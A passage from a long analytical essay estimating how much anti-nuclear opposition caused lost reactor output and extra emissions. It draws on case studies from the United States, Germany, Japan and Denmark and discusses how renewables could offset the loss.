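More than half of that last increase occurs only when the delay and the high interest rate are combined. If a utility could have survived either problem but not both, high interest rates do not reduce the causal responsibility of a group whose lawsuit caused the delay. But the economics alone would probably have prevented most of the plants that utilities never ordered after 1974. This is much less certain for the half-built plants that utilities abandoned in the early 1980s.

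### State moratoria and public opinion

In 1976 California banned new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Several other states later passed similar laws, and the US Supreme Court upheld California's in 1983. San Diego Gas and Electric abandoned its Sundesert project in 1978 after failing to get an exemption, so the law seems to have stopped at least one plant. But by 1976 utilities nationwide were filing only four applications a year to build reactors. Most of the moratoria therefore blocked plants that hardly any utilities were trying to build, although they may have discouraged a revival later.

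The public had not turned against nuclear power when the orders collapsed. In June 1976 Californians voted by about two to one against a ballot measure that would have imposed tougher restrictions than the new law. Opinion changed more sharply after accidents. In Finland the share of people with a positive view fell from 35 to 22 per cent after Chernobyl, and the share with a negative view rose from 32 to 44 per cent. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports these figures and a fall in American support from 62 per cent in 2010 to 44 per cent in 2016, after Fukushima. Campaigners may have helped persuade frightened people to vote against nuclear power, but polls like these cannot separate the campaigners' influence from that of the news.

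### What other countries show

Many countries had large anti-nuclear movements in the 1970s, but their reactor programmes turned out very differently. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared four of these countries in a 1986 article, *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*. He classified each by how easily outsiders could influence policy and how well the government could carry out the policies it chose.

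| Country | Access for outsiders | Government's capacity to act | Effect of the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Closed | Strong | Very little change |
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Parties took up the issue and limited the programme |
| United States | Open | Weak | Delay and stalemate |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Confrontation, delay and stalemate |

France is the best evidence that protest alone could not stop a nuclear programme. Its government decided in 1974 to expand nuclear power rapidly and relied on a single state-owned utility. Despite large and sometimes violent demonstrations, France had 43 operating reactors by 1985, more than any country except the United States. The clearest exception was Plogoff in Brittany, where François Mitterrand dropped a planned plant after winning the presidency in 1981. West German campaigners, by contrast, could use regional courts and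 stop work site by site, as they did at Wyhl.

The sociologist James Jasper gives the movements less credit in *Nuclear Politics* (1990), which compares France, Sweden and the United States. He argues that the three countries had similar plans and protests in the mid-1970s, and that they diverged because of the choices of politicians, officials and utility managers. French officials believed in the technology and went ahead with their plans. American utilities responded to costs. In Sweden, nuclear power divided the political parties, and after a referendum in 1980, parliament limited the programme to twelve reactors and planned to close them eventually.

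Both accounts suggest that opposition had little effect where the government was determined to build, but they disagree about how much difference it made elsewhere. Four countries are too few to settle this, especially since their economic conditions also differed. France had little coal or gas of its own and a national utility that could borrow cheaply, while the United States had plenty of coal and dozens of separate utilities. Benson's much larger comparison found that reactors took longer to build where local and regional governments had more power, which fits Kitschelt's argument, but the result did not hold in all of his checks.

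The clearest case is Austria, which is outside these comparisons. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent against starting up their first reactor, which had already been built at Zwentendorf. The construction money had been spent, demand was no longer the obstacle, and the result would have changed if less than one per cent of voters had switched sides.

### Chernobyl and the effect of an accident

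Makarin and colleagues used the 1986 Chernobyl accident to investigate why reactor construction slowed down. They took yearly figures for the 34 countries that have built a nuclear plant and compared how fast each country's number of operating reactors grew before and after the accident. Some versions of the analysis also adjusted for income or for the country's long-term trend. After the accident, the average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year. The drop was 0.7 to 1.2 a year in the 15 democracies and 0 to 0.3 in the other 19 countries.

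These figures don't isolate Chernobyl's effect from everything else that changed around 1986, because news of the accident reached every country, leaving none for comparison. Oil prices also collapsed that year, which made alternatives to nuclear power cheaper. Reactors also open long after the decision to build them. Diablo Canyon's reactors opened almost two decades after PG&E applied to build them. Fewer reactors opened in the late 1980s in large part because utilities had ordered so few in the late 1970s. An accident could still have an immediate effect by delaying plants under construction, and *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier version of the research, attributes the slowdown in democracies to such delays.

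The research also examines who took advantage of the accident, focusing on the fossil fuel industry. Across some 37,000 votes by members of the US Congress on nuclear bills, donations from fossil fuel companies were associated with more anti-nuclear votes after Chernobyl, but not before. American newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became more likely to speak against nuclear power.

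None of this measures the effect of environmental groups. Makarin and colleagues describe them as a second source of opposition and mention that an oil executive gave Friends of the Earth $200,000 in 1970, but they have no systematic data on the groups' funding. Their results mainly weaken the case against the groups, since an industry with money at stake was also working against nuclear power. A study that isolated the groups' effect would need to compare places with similar reactor programmes and similar exposure to the accident, but where the groups differed in strength for unrelated reasons.

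### A direct estimate for Germany

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked for historical cases in which campaigners had restrained a technology. He estimates that protest raised the probability of Germany's phase-out of nuclear power between 2011 and 2023 by 10 to 30 percentage points, which is a rare numerical estimate of what protest achieved. He argues that the Greens had built a party on the issue, and that mass demonstrations after Fukushima threatened Angela Merkel's government in state elections.

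The number is little more than an informed guess. Harrison spent two to four hours on each case and did not calculate the range from data, although he calls it a confidence interval. He says he has taken part in protests against AI and may have overlooked important factors. He also writes that Italy never introduced nuclear power, but it built several reactors and closed them after a referendum in 1987. His estimate concerns a decision to close working plants, so it cannot be applied directly to reactors that were never built.

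By the late 1970s, most American utilities no longer had much incentive to order a reactor. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists nuclear power among technologies that people had an incentive to pursue but did not, a description that fits the American record poorly.

### How large the causal share was

No study directly measures what share of the lost nuclear electricity was due to the opposition, so any range rests on judgement. The ranges below cover electricity that cancelled or never-ordered reactors would have generated, and they assume that the accidents would have happened even without the opposition.

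| Country and period | Causal share | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| United States, before March 1979 | 5–20% | Demand slowed, and applications collapsed while permits were getting quicker |
| United States, 1979–90 | 10–35% | The accident drove most new rules, but delay was very expensive at high interest rates |
| United States, since 1990 | 0–10% | Cost overruns and cheap gas |
| France, 1974–90 | 0–10% | The programme went ahead, with Plogoff the main exception |
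| West Germany, 1975–90 | 20–50% | Courts and occupations blocked particular sites, but demand also slowed |
| Sweden, 1976–90 | 20–60% | Party conflict and the referendum capped a programme that was nearly complete |
| Austria, 1978 | 80–100% | A very close vote stopped a finished plant |

The American figures matter most for emissions because the United States cancelled far more reactors than the smaller countries. The upper end for 1979 to 1990 assumes that the groups caused a good part of the delay and that many half-finished plants would have survived without it. The figure since 1990 is low because delays and cost overruns ended projects such as V.C. Summer in South Carolina, which its owners abandoned in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The campaigns of the 1970s may have left behind the rules and inexperience that made such projects so expensive, which would justify a higher figure.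 But builders would have been out of practice anyway after decades in which hardly anyone ordered a reactor.

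## What replaced the lost nuclear electricity

However much of the loss environmentalist opposition caused, losing a reactor adds carbon emissions only if dirtier sources replace its electricity. Closures of working plants are the best evidence, because there are records of what the reactor generated and what other plants generated after it stopped. For a reactor that was never built, researchers have to guess both how much it would have generated and which sources supplied that electricity instead.

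Even for a closed plant, comparing emissions before and after is not enough, because demand, fuel prices and the weather change too. The better studies account for how grid operators choose which plants to run. Operators start with the plants that have the lowest running costs, usually wind, solar and nuclear, and then add coal and gas plants until supply meets demand. When a reactor closes, wind turbines are already producing all they can, so the replacement electricity comes from plants with spare capacity, which on most grids burn fossil fuels.

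### San Onofre, 2012

The San Onofre plant, on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego, had two reactors and supplied about 8 per cent of California's electricity. On 31 January 2012 operators shut down one reactor after detecting a small leak in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water for the turbine. The other reactor was already off for refuelling, and neither ran again.

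In *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure*, Davis and Hausman (2015) worked out how much each of California's other plants had typically generated at each level of demand before San Onofre closed. They then treated the loss of San Onofre's output as an equal rise in demand on those plants, and compared the prediction with what happened. Gas plants within California replaced most of the lost output. In the first twelve months, carbon dioxide emissions rose by 9 million tons and the extra gas generation cost $350 million. When demand was high, the power lines from the north could not carry enough electricity, so plants in Southern California supplied up to 75 per cent of the missing output, including some expensive plants not predicted to run.

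Some independent evidence supports the method. It identified two southern plants, Alamitos and Redondo, that were generating much less than predicted. Federal regulators had alleged market manipulation at the same two plants, and JP Morgan paid more than $400 million in fines.

Environmental groups fought the plant's restart after the leak. Southern California Edison, the operator, submitted a plan in October 2012 to restart one reactor, initially at 70 per cent power. Friends of the Earth petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to treat this as a change to the plant's licence, which would require a public hearing, and a licensing board sided with the group in May 2013. The company retired the plant the next month. Breakthrough Institute's *San Onofre Nuclear Closure to Boost State Carbon Emissions* attributes the closure to delays in the approval process, which could have lasted more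 than another year.

The owner also had financial reasons to close San Onofre. Davis and Hausman calculate that running the plant cost about as much each year as the gas generation that replaced it, and conclude that closing it probably made sense for the company. Even if the petition was decisive, the restart it blocked would at first have restored only about a third of the plant's former output. Breakthrough Institute's *Closure of San Onofre Nuclear Power Plant Increased Emissions in California* puts the total increase in emissions at 37 million tonnes, but that figure covers the loss of both reactors, and the damaged steam generators account for much of it.

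### The Tennessee Valley, 1985

In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear plants, and both stayed closed for several years. The closures followed safety problems that came to light as federal inspectors became stricter after Three Mile Island. Environmental groups were not directly involved.

Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, studied how the closures affected air quality and newborns. Coal plants in the region replaced almost all the lost electricity, climatechange.ie reports, but some increased their output much more than others. The Paradise plant in Kentucky supplied nearly a quarter of the extra coal power, and particulate concentrations nearby rose by 27 per cent in the following 18 months. Eagle News' *Surge in coal pollution led to smaller newborns* quotes Severnini's estimate that average birth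 weight fell by about 134 grams after the shutdown, with the damage concentrated in the most polluted places.

Because some coal plants responded more than others, Severnini could compare heavily affected counties with others in the same region, which is more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison. But a small number of counties near a few plants could have changed for other reasons, and he says only that infant health "may have deteriorated". The evidence that coal replaced nuclear power is much stronger than the evidence on birth weight.

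### Indian Point, 2020–21

Riverkeeper, an environmental group that campaigns to protect the Hudson River, had a more direct role at Indian Point, north of New York City. The group and the state government had spent years opposing the renewal of the plant's licences. In January 2017 they signed an agreement with the owner, Entergy, to close the last two reactors. One shut in April 2020 and the other in April 2021.

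Gas replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity in New York State. According to the US Energy Information Administration, nuclear power's share of the state's generation fell from about a third in 2019 to just over a fifth in 2022, while the share of gas rose from somewhat more than a third to nearly half. This was expected, since the state's grid operator had concluded in 2017 that supply would remain reliable without Indian Point, provided that three gas plants then planned or under construction came into service.

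The two reactors had a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, twice that of the reactor in the earlier calculations. If gas replaced all their output, emissions would rise by about 7.6 million tonnes a year. That exact figure can't be confirmed from the state's statistics, because the pandemic reduced demand in 2020 and trade with neighbouring grids also changed.

Riverkeeper probably contributed substantially to Indian Point's closure, but other causes also mattered a lot. Entergy blamed low electricity prices as well as the legal fight, and low prices were a real problem for nuclear plants. Davis and Hausman found that peak wholesale prices in the United States fell by about half between 2007 and 2012, mostly because of cheap shale gas, while the cost of running reactors rose. Entergy had already closed its Vermont Yankee plant under the same market conditions.

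### Japan after Fukushima

Japan's reactors stopped one after another following the accident in March 2011, and by May 2012 none was running. Most had shut for routine inspections and then could not get approval to restart. The accident, a new regulator and reluctant local governors explain most of this. Campaigners became more important later, when large crowds demonstrated in Tokyo and residents went to court. In March 2016, for example, one lawsuit stopped two reactors at Takahama for about a year.

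Fossil fuels replaced the nuclear electricity, and power became more expensive. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that people responded by using less energy, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result. An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), also claimed that stopping the reactors had killed more people than the accident. For the accident's death toll, a research brief by Neidell and colleagues uses an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Reaching that conclusion within four years requires extrapolating from the places studied to the whole country. The summary of the 2021 version omits the claim, and the narrower finding about cold-weather deaths is safer to rely on.

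When people turn the heating down, as in the Japanese case, part of the lost electricity is not replaced, so emissions rise by less than they otherwise would. Counting only carbon makes this look like a benefit because it leaves out the effects of colder homes on the people living in them.

### Germany's phase-out, 2000–2023

German opponents of nuclear power were able to write the policy themselves after the Greens entered the national government in 1998 as the junior partner of the Social Democrats. In 2000 the coalition reached an agreement with the utilities, and a 2002 law banned new reactors and gave each existing one a quota of electricity to generate before it closed. The last quotas would have run out in about 2022. Only two old reactors had closed under this law when Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition decided in late 2010 to let the rest run longer, the newest of them into the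 2030s.

The accident at Fukushima undid this within months. About 250,000 people protested across Germany in the following weeks. Merkel's government suspended the extensions for three months and took eight reactors offline. That summer parliament made those closures permanent and set dates for the remaining nine. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 delayed the final three closures until April 2023. The dates and capacities below come from *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), a report for the pro-nuclear environmental group WePlanet and the Anthropocene Institute.

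| Final closure | Reactors | Capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | Eight, including Biblis A and B | 8,422 |
| June 2015 | Grafenrheinfeld | 1,275 |
| December 2017 | Gundremmingen B | 1,284 |
| December 2019 | Philippsburg 2 | 1,402 |
| December 2021 | Brokdorf, Grohnde, Gundremmingen C | 4,058 |
| April 2023 | Isar 2, Emsland, Neckarwestheim 2 | 4,055 |

The first row overstates what Germany lost in 2011 because two of the eight reactors were already idle, Brunsbüttel since 2007 and Krümmel since 2009.

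The loss from the phase-out depends on which earlier policy it is compared with. The 2011 decision closed the newest reactors ten years or more earlier than Merkel's 2010 plan would have. It changed much less relative to the 2002 law, which would have closed the reactors by about 2022 anyway. Defenders of the 2011 decision can fairly cite the 2002 law, but this doesn't help the anti-nuclear movement as a whole, because the movement's own party had negotiated that law.

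### What took the place of Germany's reactors

The most careful study is *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020). They assembled hourly data from 2010 to 2017 on demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant output. They trained a machine-learning model to predict how much each plant would generate in given conditions, and tested it on data held back from training. They then ran the model for every hour with the closures and again with the reactors still operating, and used the difference to estimate the phase-out's effect.

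They found that Germany lost an average of 53.2 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal plants replaced 28.5 billion of these, gas plants 8.3 billion and trade with neighbouring countries 10.2 billion. Lignite, a soft brown coal that is dirtier than hard coal, accounted for most of the rest. German power plants emitted 36.3 million tonnes, or 13 per cent, more carbon dioxide a year than they would have without this loss. That figure excludes emissions from foreign plants that made up for the change in trade.

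If Germany's reactors had stayed open, its new wind and solar power would have pushed coal plants off the grid. The statistics seem to show renewables replacing the reactors, because coal generation was about the same in 2017 as in 2010, while renewable capacity more than doubled, from 52 to 112 gigawatts. Germany even exported more electricity than before. Sigmar Gabriel, the Social Democratic minister in charge of the energy transition, acknowledged in a 2014 letter to Sweden's prime minister, quoted by Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, that "we cannot simultaneously quit nuclear energy and coal-based power generation". Germany later set 2038 as its final date for ending coal power, sixteen years after the date it had set for nuclear.

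A better defence of the phase-out is that Germany built some of its wind and solar power because it was closing reactors. In 2010 the government aimed to get 30 per cent of its electricity from renewables by 2020, and after the phase-out decision it raised the target to 35 per cent. To test this defence, Jarvis and colleagues assumed that without the phase-out, renewable output would have been 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year lower by 2017, which they regard as an upper limit. On that assumption, the climate damage they attribute to the phase-out falls from $1.8 billion to $1.3 billion a year, or from about 36 million to 26 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at their price of $50 a tonne. That reduction looks too large for the change they report in fossil generation, about 5 billion kilowatt-hours, so 26 million tonnes is best treated as a rough lower estimate.

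Jarvis and colleagues' published version (2022) also finds that mainly coal and imports replaced the lost nuclear electricity. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, adds that the effect lasted through 2019, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. Jarvis and colleagues' estimate of the cost to society fell from $12 billion a year in the 2020 version to between €3 and €8 billion in the published one. The figures for tonnes and deaths here come from the 2020 version and are approximate.

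### Deaths from air pollution and from accidents

More than 70 per cent of the cost in the 2020 version came from local air pollution. Jarvis and colleagues calculated from power plants' reported emissions that the phase-out caused more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. When they used readings from air-quality monitors near the plants instead, the damages were only about half as large, which implies around 540 deaths at the value they put on a life. They prefer the higher figure because that method covers more pollutants and follows them over longer distances.

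These coal deaths matter for the groups' safety goal as well as their climate goal, because a group that opposes reactors to protect people from radiation has to weigh them against the risk of an accident. Jarvis and colleagues calculated how large that risk would have to be to justify the phase-out. They assumed that the phase-out would reduce nuclear output for 21 years and cost $250 billion in total, and that an accident like Fukushima would cost $750 billion. The phase-out would then break even if it prevented a one in three chance of such an accident. With the lower costs in the published version, the chance would still have to be between 10 and 25 per cent.

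The real chance was far smaller. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world has a 50 per cent chance of an accident on that scale every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so its share of that risk implies a less than 1 per cent chance of such an accident there over 21 years. Someone might still accept many scattered deaths to avoid a small chance of evacuating a large region, but only if they disliked that risk very strongly.

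The number of deaths also depends on what replaces nuclear power. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study* describes a simulation by a team from MIT and the University of California, Davis, in which every American reactor closed. Coal, gas and oil plants filled the gap in the model, and a second model traced how their pollution spread. S&P Global's *Total US nuclear shutdown would increase air pollution mortality* (2023) reports the result as 5,200 more deaths a year from air pollution, and another 80,000 to 100,000 from the effects on the climate. American reactors generate nearly 800 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the air-pollution figure is about 7 deaths per billion kilowatt-hours, compared with about 21 for the higher German estimate. The American figure is probably lower because American grids can use much more gas, which produces far less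 soot and sulphur than coal.

### Why the German totals differ so much

Totals for the whole German phase-out vary by a factor of four, even among people who agree that it was a mistake.

| Source | Period | Extra emissions (million tonnes) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues, 2020 version | 2011–17 | about 250 | about 7,500 |
| Pineda and colleagues | to 2023 | 230 | 5,800 |
| WePlanet, earlier edition | 2011–23 | 730 | 19,200 |
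| Núñez-Mujica and colleagues | 2011 to March 2026 | 950 | about 24,000 |

The first row multiplies the annual estimates by the 6.8 years from March 2011 to the end of 2017. The second comes from *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a 2025 preprint by Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues that shares two authors with the source of the last row. The preprint uses hourly data, and the main European source of such data begins in 2015, so it may leave out the first few years. That would explain only part of the gap, because most of the lost output came later.

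Núñez-Mujica and colleagues used a simpler method. They assumed that Germany's nuclear output would have stayed at its 2010 level until 2026, and subtracted what the reactors actually generated. This gives a loss of about 1,100 billion kilowatt-hours, though their list of key findings also gives 800 billion. They then assigned coal 98 per cent of the loss up to 2023. The earlier edition, from WePlanet, did the same.

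Both assumptions raise the total. Jarvis and colleagues found that coal supplied only about two-thirds of the replacement, and gas and trade supplied the rest. At their average rate of about 680 grams per kilowatt-hour, a loss of 1,100 billion kilowatt-hours would mean about 750 million tonnes instead of 950 million. Some of the oldest reactors might also have closed by 2026 for technical or financial reasons. The 950 million tonne figure is therefore best seen as an upper estimate.

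### The larger counterfactuals

Some of the best-known numbers in this debate cover the whole world or several decades, and they answer different questions from the closure studies.

Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013) that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution and 64 billion tonnes of emissions between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that almost all of the electricity would otherwise have come from coal, which is reasonable for much of the period but too pessimistic for countries that had gas or could have built more dams. Their estimate shows how valuable a reactor can be, but it doesn't measure the harm done by the opposition, because it covers emissions avoided by reactors that ran despite it.

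In *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany after the Fukushima accident* (2019), Kharecha and Makiko Sato calculated that the two countries could have prevented 28,000 deaths and 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2011 and 2017 by cutting coal power instead of nuclear power. They compared what happened with a better policy, whereas Jarvis and colleagues compared it with what the grid would have done if the reactors had simply stayed open. The two comparisons differ greatly for Japan, where gas and oil replaced much of the lost output. Japan also had a safety reason, unrelated to environmental groups, to stop its reactors for a time.

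In *What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?* (2024), Jan Emblemsvåg estimates that Germany spent €696 billion on its energy transition from 2002 to 2022 and reduced its emissions by 25 per cent. He argues that Germany could have cut emissions by a further 73 per cent for half the money if it had kept its reactors and built new ones.

His argument for keeping existing reactors is much stronger than his argument for building new ones. Finland began building a reactor at Olkiluoto in 2005, and it went into regular service in 2023. France began one at Flamanville in 2007, and it first supplied the grid at the end of 2024. German builders might have done better with a long series of orders, but nothing in recent European experience suggests that they would have finished a whole fleet by 2022. The €696 billion figure is also doubtful, since it adds €310 billion of subsidies to €387 billion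 of investment. The subsidies exist largely to pay investors back, so the sum probably counts some of the same money twice.

### Cleaner grids and emission caps

The climate harm from closing a reactor usually shrinks over time, partly because the source of the replacement electricity changes. In 2011, coal plants replaced most of the output lost when a German reactor closed. Many of those plants had closed by the early 2020s, and Núñez-Mujica and colleagues note that gas has supplied a growing share of the replacement since 2023. At the IPCC's median rates, replacing nuclear power with gas instead of coal cuts the extra emissions per kilowatt-hour by about 40 per cent.

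The extra emissions decline more slowly than the growth of renewables suggests, because the wind turbines and solar panels would have run even without the closure. Fossil plants replace the lost electricity whenever some of them have spare capacity, and the extra emissions fall to zero only in hours when there is more wind and solar power than the grid can use. Those hours are becoming more common, but fossil plants are still needed on windless winter evenings. In the longer run, a closure can also lead investors to build more clean capacity, which the hourly models cannot fully account for.

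Emission caps also make the phase-out's effect on emissions harder to calculate. Since 2005 the European Union has required power plants and large factories to hand in an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and it limits the number of allowances. If German coal plants burn more coal, they need more allowances, which raises the price and gives the owners of a Spanish steelworks or a Polish power station a reason to cut emissions. If the cap is fixed and companies eventually use every allowance, the phase-out moves emissions around Europe without increasing the total.

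After the financial crisis, companies had far more allowances under the cap than they needed, and for much of the 2010s the price stayed below €10 a tonne. German coal plants could use the surplus without forcing anyone else to cut emissions immediately. Because companies can save allowances for later, this might still have meant lower emissions in the future. But since 2019 the EU has moved part of the surplus into a reserve, and since 2023 it has cancelled many of the allowances held there. Some of the allowances that coal plants used after 2011 would probably otherwise have ended up in the reserve and been cancelled. To that extent, the phase-out increased Europe's total emissions. The share that would have been cancelled depends on what would have happened to allowances over several decades, so any exact percentage would be a guess.

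The cap also affects critics' cost estimates. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues count 950 million tonnes of extra emissions and a further €74 billion for the allowances to cover them. If the cap was working fully, other companies made equal cuts and the extra tonnes did not raise Europe's total emissions. If it wasn't, allowances were cheap for much of the period, and the €78 a tonne they use is far too high for those years. The cap does not protect people living near a German coal plant, who breathe the extra smoke even if emissions fall elsewhere in Europe.

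New York belongs to a group of states that cap emissions from power plants, so cuts elsewhere in the group may have offset some of the increase in emissions after Indian Point closed. California's cap began in January 2013, so it didn't cover most of the first year without San Onofre.

### The German sum

Germany has the best data for applying the formula for the carbon attributable to the opposition. Jarvis and colleagues' main estimate is 36.3 million tonnes of extra emissions a year, which falls to about 26 million when they assume faster renewable growth. If coal had replaced all the lost electricity, the figure would be 43 million at the IPCC's median emission rates.

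The causal share is much harder to estimate. Harrison's guess that protest raised the probability of the phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points is probably too low here, because it covers only protest and leaves out much of what the Greens achieved in government, including the 2002 law, which gave Merkel a ready-made plan to return to. After Fukushima, France and Britain kept their reactors running, so the accident alone did not force a government to close working plants. But frightened voters might have demanded closures in 2011 even without an organised movement, and the Social Democrats had their own reasons to prefer coal, including close ties to the coal industry. A range of 30 to 70 per cent seems reasonable, but the table includes higher and lower values for readers who disagree.

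| Causal share | Faster renewables (26 Mt a year) | Main estimate (36.3 Mt a year) | All coal (43 Mt a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 30% | 7.8 | 10.9 | 12.9 |
| 50% | 13.0 | 18.2 | 21.5 |
| 70% | 18.2 | 25.4 | 30.1 |
| 90% | 23.4 | 32.7 | 38.7 |

The carbon figures in the table are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. With a causal share of 30 to 70 per cent, the main estimate is 11 to 25 million tonnes a year, or roughly 75 to 175 million tonnes from March 2011 to the end of 2017. Applying the same shares to the two estimates of deaths gives 160 to 770 deaths a year. If the European cap eventually cancelled half of the extra emissions, every carbon figure in the table would halve, but the number of deaths in Germany would not change.

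The first column accounts for wind and solar power that Germany may have built because of the phase-out. It excludes any emissions savings from solar panels and wind turbines that other countries bought because German demand had made them cheaper. Those savings would have to reach 11 to 25 million tonnes a year to cancel the main estimate.

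## Whether the opposition helped renewable energy enough to offset the loss

The best defence of the anti-nuclear movement is that its members also built wind turbines, pressed for laws that paid people to generate clean electricity, and helped create the mass market that made solar panels cheap. If they deserve enough of the credit for that, the movement may have prevented more emissions than it caused, even in Germany.

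### Wind power in Denmark

Denmark relied on imported oil for about 88 per cent of its energy in 1970, and after the 1973 embargo its main utility decided to build reactors. Opponents responded in early 1974 by founding the Organisation for Nuclear Information (OOA in Danish). *Denmark Short Country Report* (Meyer 2019) says the government accepted the group's demands to leave the decision to parliament and to hold a national debate on energy first, and that it paid for the debate. The government postponed licensing in 1976, parliament excluded nuclear power from the country's energy plans in March 1985, and Denmark never built a commercial reactor.

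The campaigners also had to say what Denmark should use instead of nuclear power. In February 1975 some of them founded a sister organisation, OVE, to promote the alternatives. According to Winds of Change's *OVE (The Organisation for Sustainable Energy)*, OVE connected people across the country who were building their own turbines, arranged meetings for them and lobbied politicians in Copenhagen. In 1978 a radical community at Tvind, in Jutland, put up a two-megawatt turbine, which was still running when Gipe wrote *Henning Holst's Short History of the Danish Wind Industry*.

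*Climate Politics and Renewable Energy in Denmark 1975‒2020* (2022) attributes the Danish wind industry to supportive public policy combined with unexpected grassroots pressure for alternatives to nuclear power. But Johansen (2021), in *Wind Energy in Denmark*, points out that the energy crisis had already given the government a reason to look for alternatives to oil. The benefit to the climate also came late. Danish power stations switched mainly from oil to coal, which for the first fifteen years generated most of the electricity that reactors might have supplied. In 1990, wind still supplied only about 2 per cent of the country's electricity.

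### The German feed-in tariff

A feed-in tariff requires utilities to buy electricity from independent producers at a fixed price. Anyone who builds a turbine then knows roughly what it will earn and can borrow against that income.

*A Struggle to Remake the Market* (Milder 2022) traces West Germany's tariff to hostility to nuclear power and anger at the utilities. The utilities controlled the grid and could pay small producers very little or refuse to connect them. The owners of some 3,500 small hydropower plants, which together generated 0.2 per cent of the country's electricity, had complained about this for years. Just after Chernobyl, one of their leaders, Manfred Lüttke, wrote to the economics minister that the new public demand for renewable energy required fair rates for small businesses. Helmut Kohl's government still supported nuclear power, but it now thought it prudent to support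 alternatives too and got the utilities to promise to raise these rates by an average of 30 per cent. In December 1990 parliament passed a two-page law that made a set rate compulsory.

German supporters of renewables argued in the 1980s that a guaranteed price, or tariff, would create demand, that demand would lead to mass production, and that renewable electricity would eventually cost less than coal or nuclear power. Officials thought it would never supply more than a tiny fraction of the country's needs. Germany had 72 megawatts of onshore wind turbines in 1990 and 53,193 in 2020. Solar power grew almost as sharply after 2000, when the coalition of Social Democrats and Greens expanded the tariff. Because the campaigners predicted this, they deserve more credit than if it had been a lucky side effect.

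### How much of the fall in solar costs to credit

In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, published on Econbrowser, Gregory Nemet of the University of Wisconsin-Madison lists seven developments behind the fall in solar energy's price. They include American government research and purchasing in the 1970s, Japanese electronics companies that sold panels for niche uses in the 1980s, and Chinese entrepreneurs who built enormous factories in the 2000s. Germany contributed its tariff of 2000, which quadrupled the market for panels, and machinery that automated their manufacture. In lecture slides, Nemet (2019) calls the German programme a "gift to the world".

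Of these developments, only the German one owed much to anti-nuclear politics. The United States and Japan paid for solar research while building reactors, and China has expanded both technologies at once. Japan introduced a rooftop subsidy in 1994, six years before Germany expanded its tariff, and MacroPolo (2021) reports that installation costs there fell by more than 65 per cent over the following decade. Solar power would therefore have become cheap without Germany, but more slowly. Nobody can divide the credit exactly, because researchers still disagree about how much of the fall in solar prices came from larger factories, manufacturing experience, subsidies or research.

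It is easier to estimate how much solar power the movement would have to be responsible for to offset the loss. The main estimate for Germany, adjusted for the movement's share of responsibility, was 11 to 25 million tonnes of extra emissions a year. If a kilowatt-hour of solar electricity replaces an even mix of coal and gas, it saves about 610 grams of emissions at the IPCC's median rates. Offsetting the German emissions would take 18 to 41 billion kilowatt-hours of additional solar power a year. The world outside Germany generated roughly 400 billion kilowatt-hours of solar power in 2017, so the movement would have to be responsible for about 5 to 10 per cent of it. By 2024, when the total had passed 2,000 billion, 1 to 2 per cent would have been enough.

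World solar output grew by about 25 per cent a year between 2017 and 2024. At that rate, having 5 to 10 per cent more solar power in a given year means being only three to six months ahead. Suppose the German tariff brought cheap solar power forward by two years, and there was a one in three chance that Germany would not have adopted the tariff without the anti-nuclear movement. The expected gain is then eight months, more than the three to six months needed. The real saving would be smaller, because some of the extra solar power met new demand in growing economies instead of replacing fossil fuels. That saving also has to offset the loss of reactors in other countries. Still, the critics can't assume that the indirect savings were negligible.

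This argument is a good defence of what the movement did up to 2000, but a poor defence of closing reactors in 2011. Germany's expanded tariff was already eleven years old by then. Germany installed more than 7,000 megawatts of solar panels a year from 2010 to 2012. In 2013, after the government had cut the tariff, installations fell by more than half, even though the phase-out continued. Germany could have kept both the tariff and the reactors, and a group could have campaigned for solar power without saying anything about reactors.

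A defender can reply that such a group would have achieved little, since people built turbines and joined the Greens because they opposed reactors. This is convincing for 1975 but much less so for 2011, when climate change had given the same people another reason to want renewables.

### Whether nuclear power crowds out renewables

Some opponents make the stronger claim that a country which builds reactors ends up with less wind and solar power than it would otherwise have. Benjamin Sovacool, Andy Stirling and three colleagues tested this in a study of 123 countries, published in *Nature Energy* in October 2020. In *Nuclear vs renewable energy and the critical importance of independent research*, Sovacool and Stirling list the three hypotheses they examined: that countries with more nuclear power have lower carbon emissions, that countries with more renewable power do, and that countries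 with more of one have less of the other.

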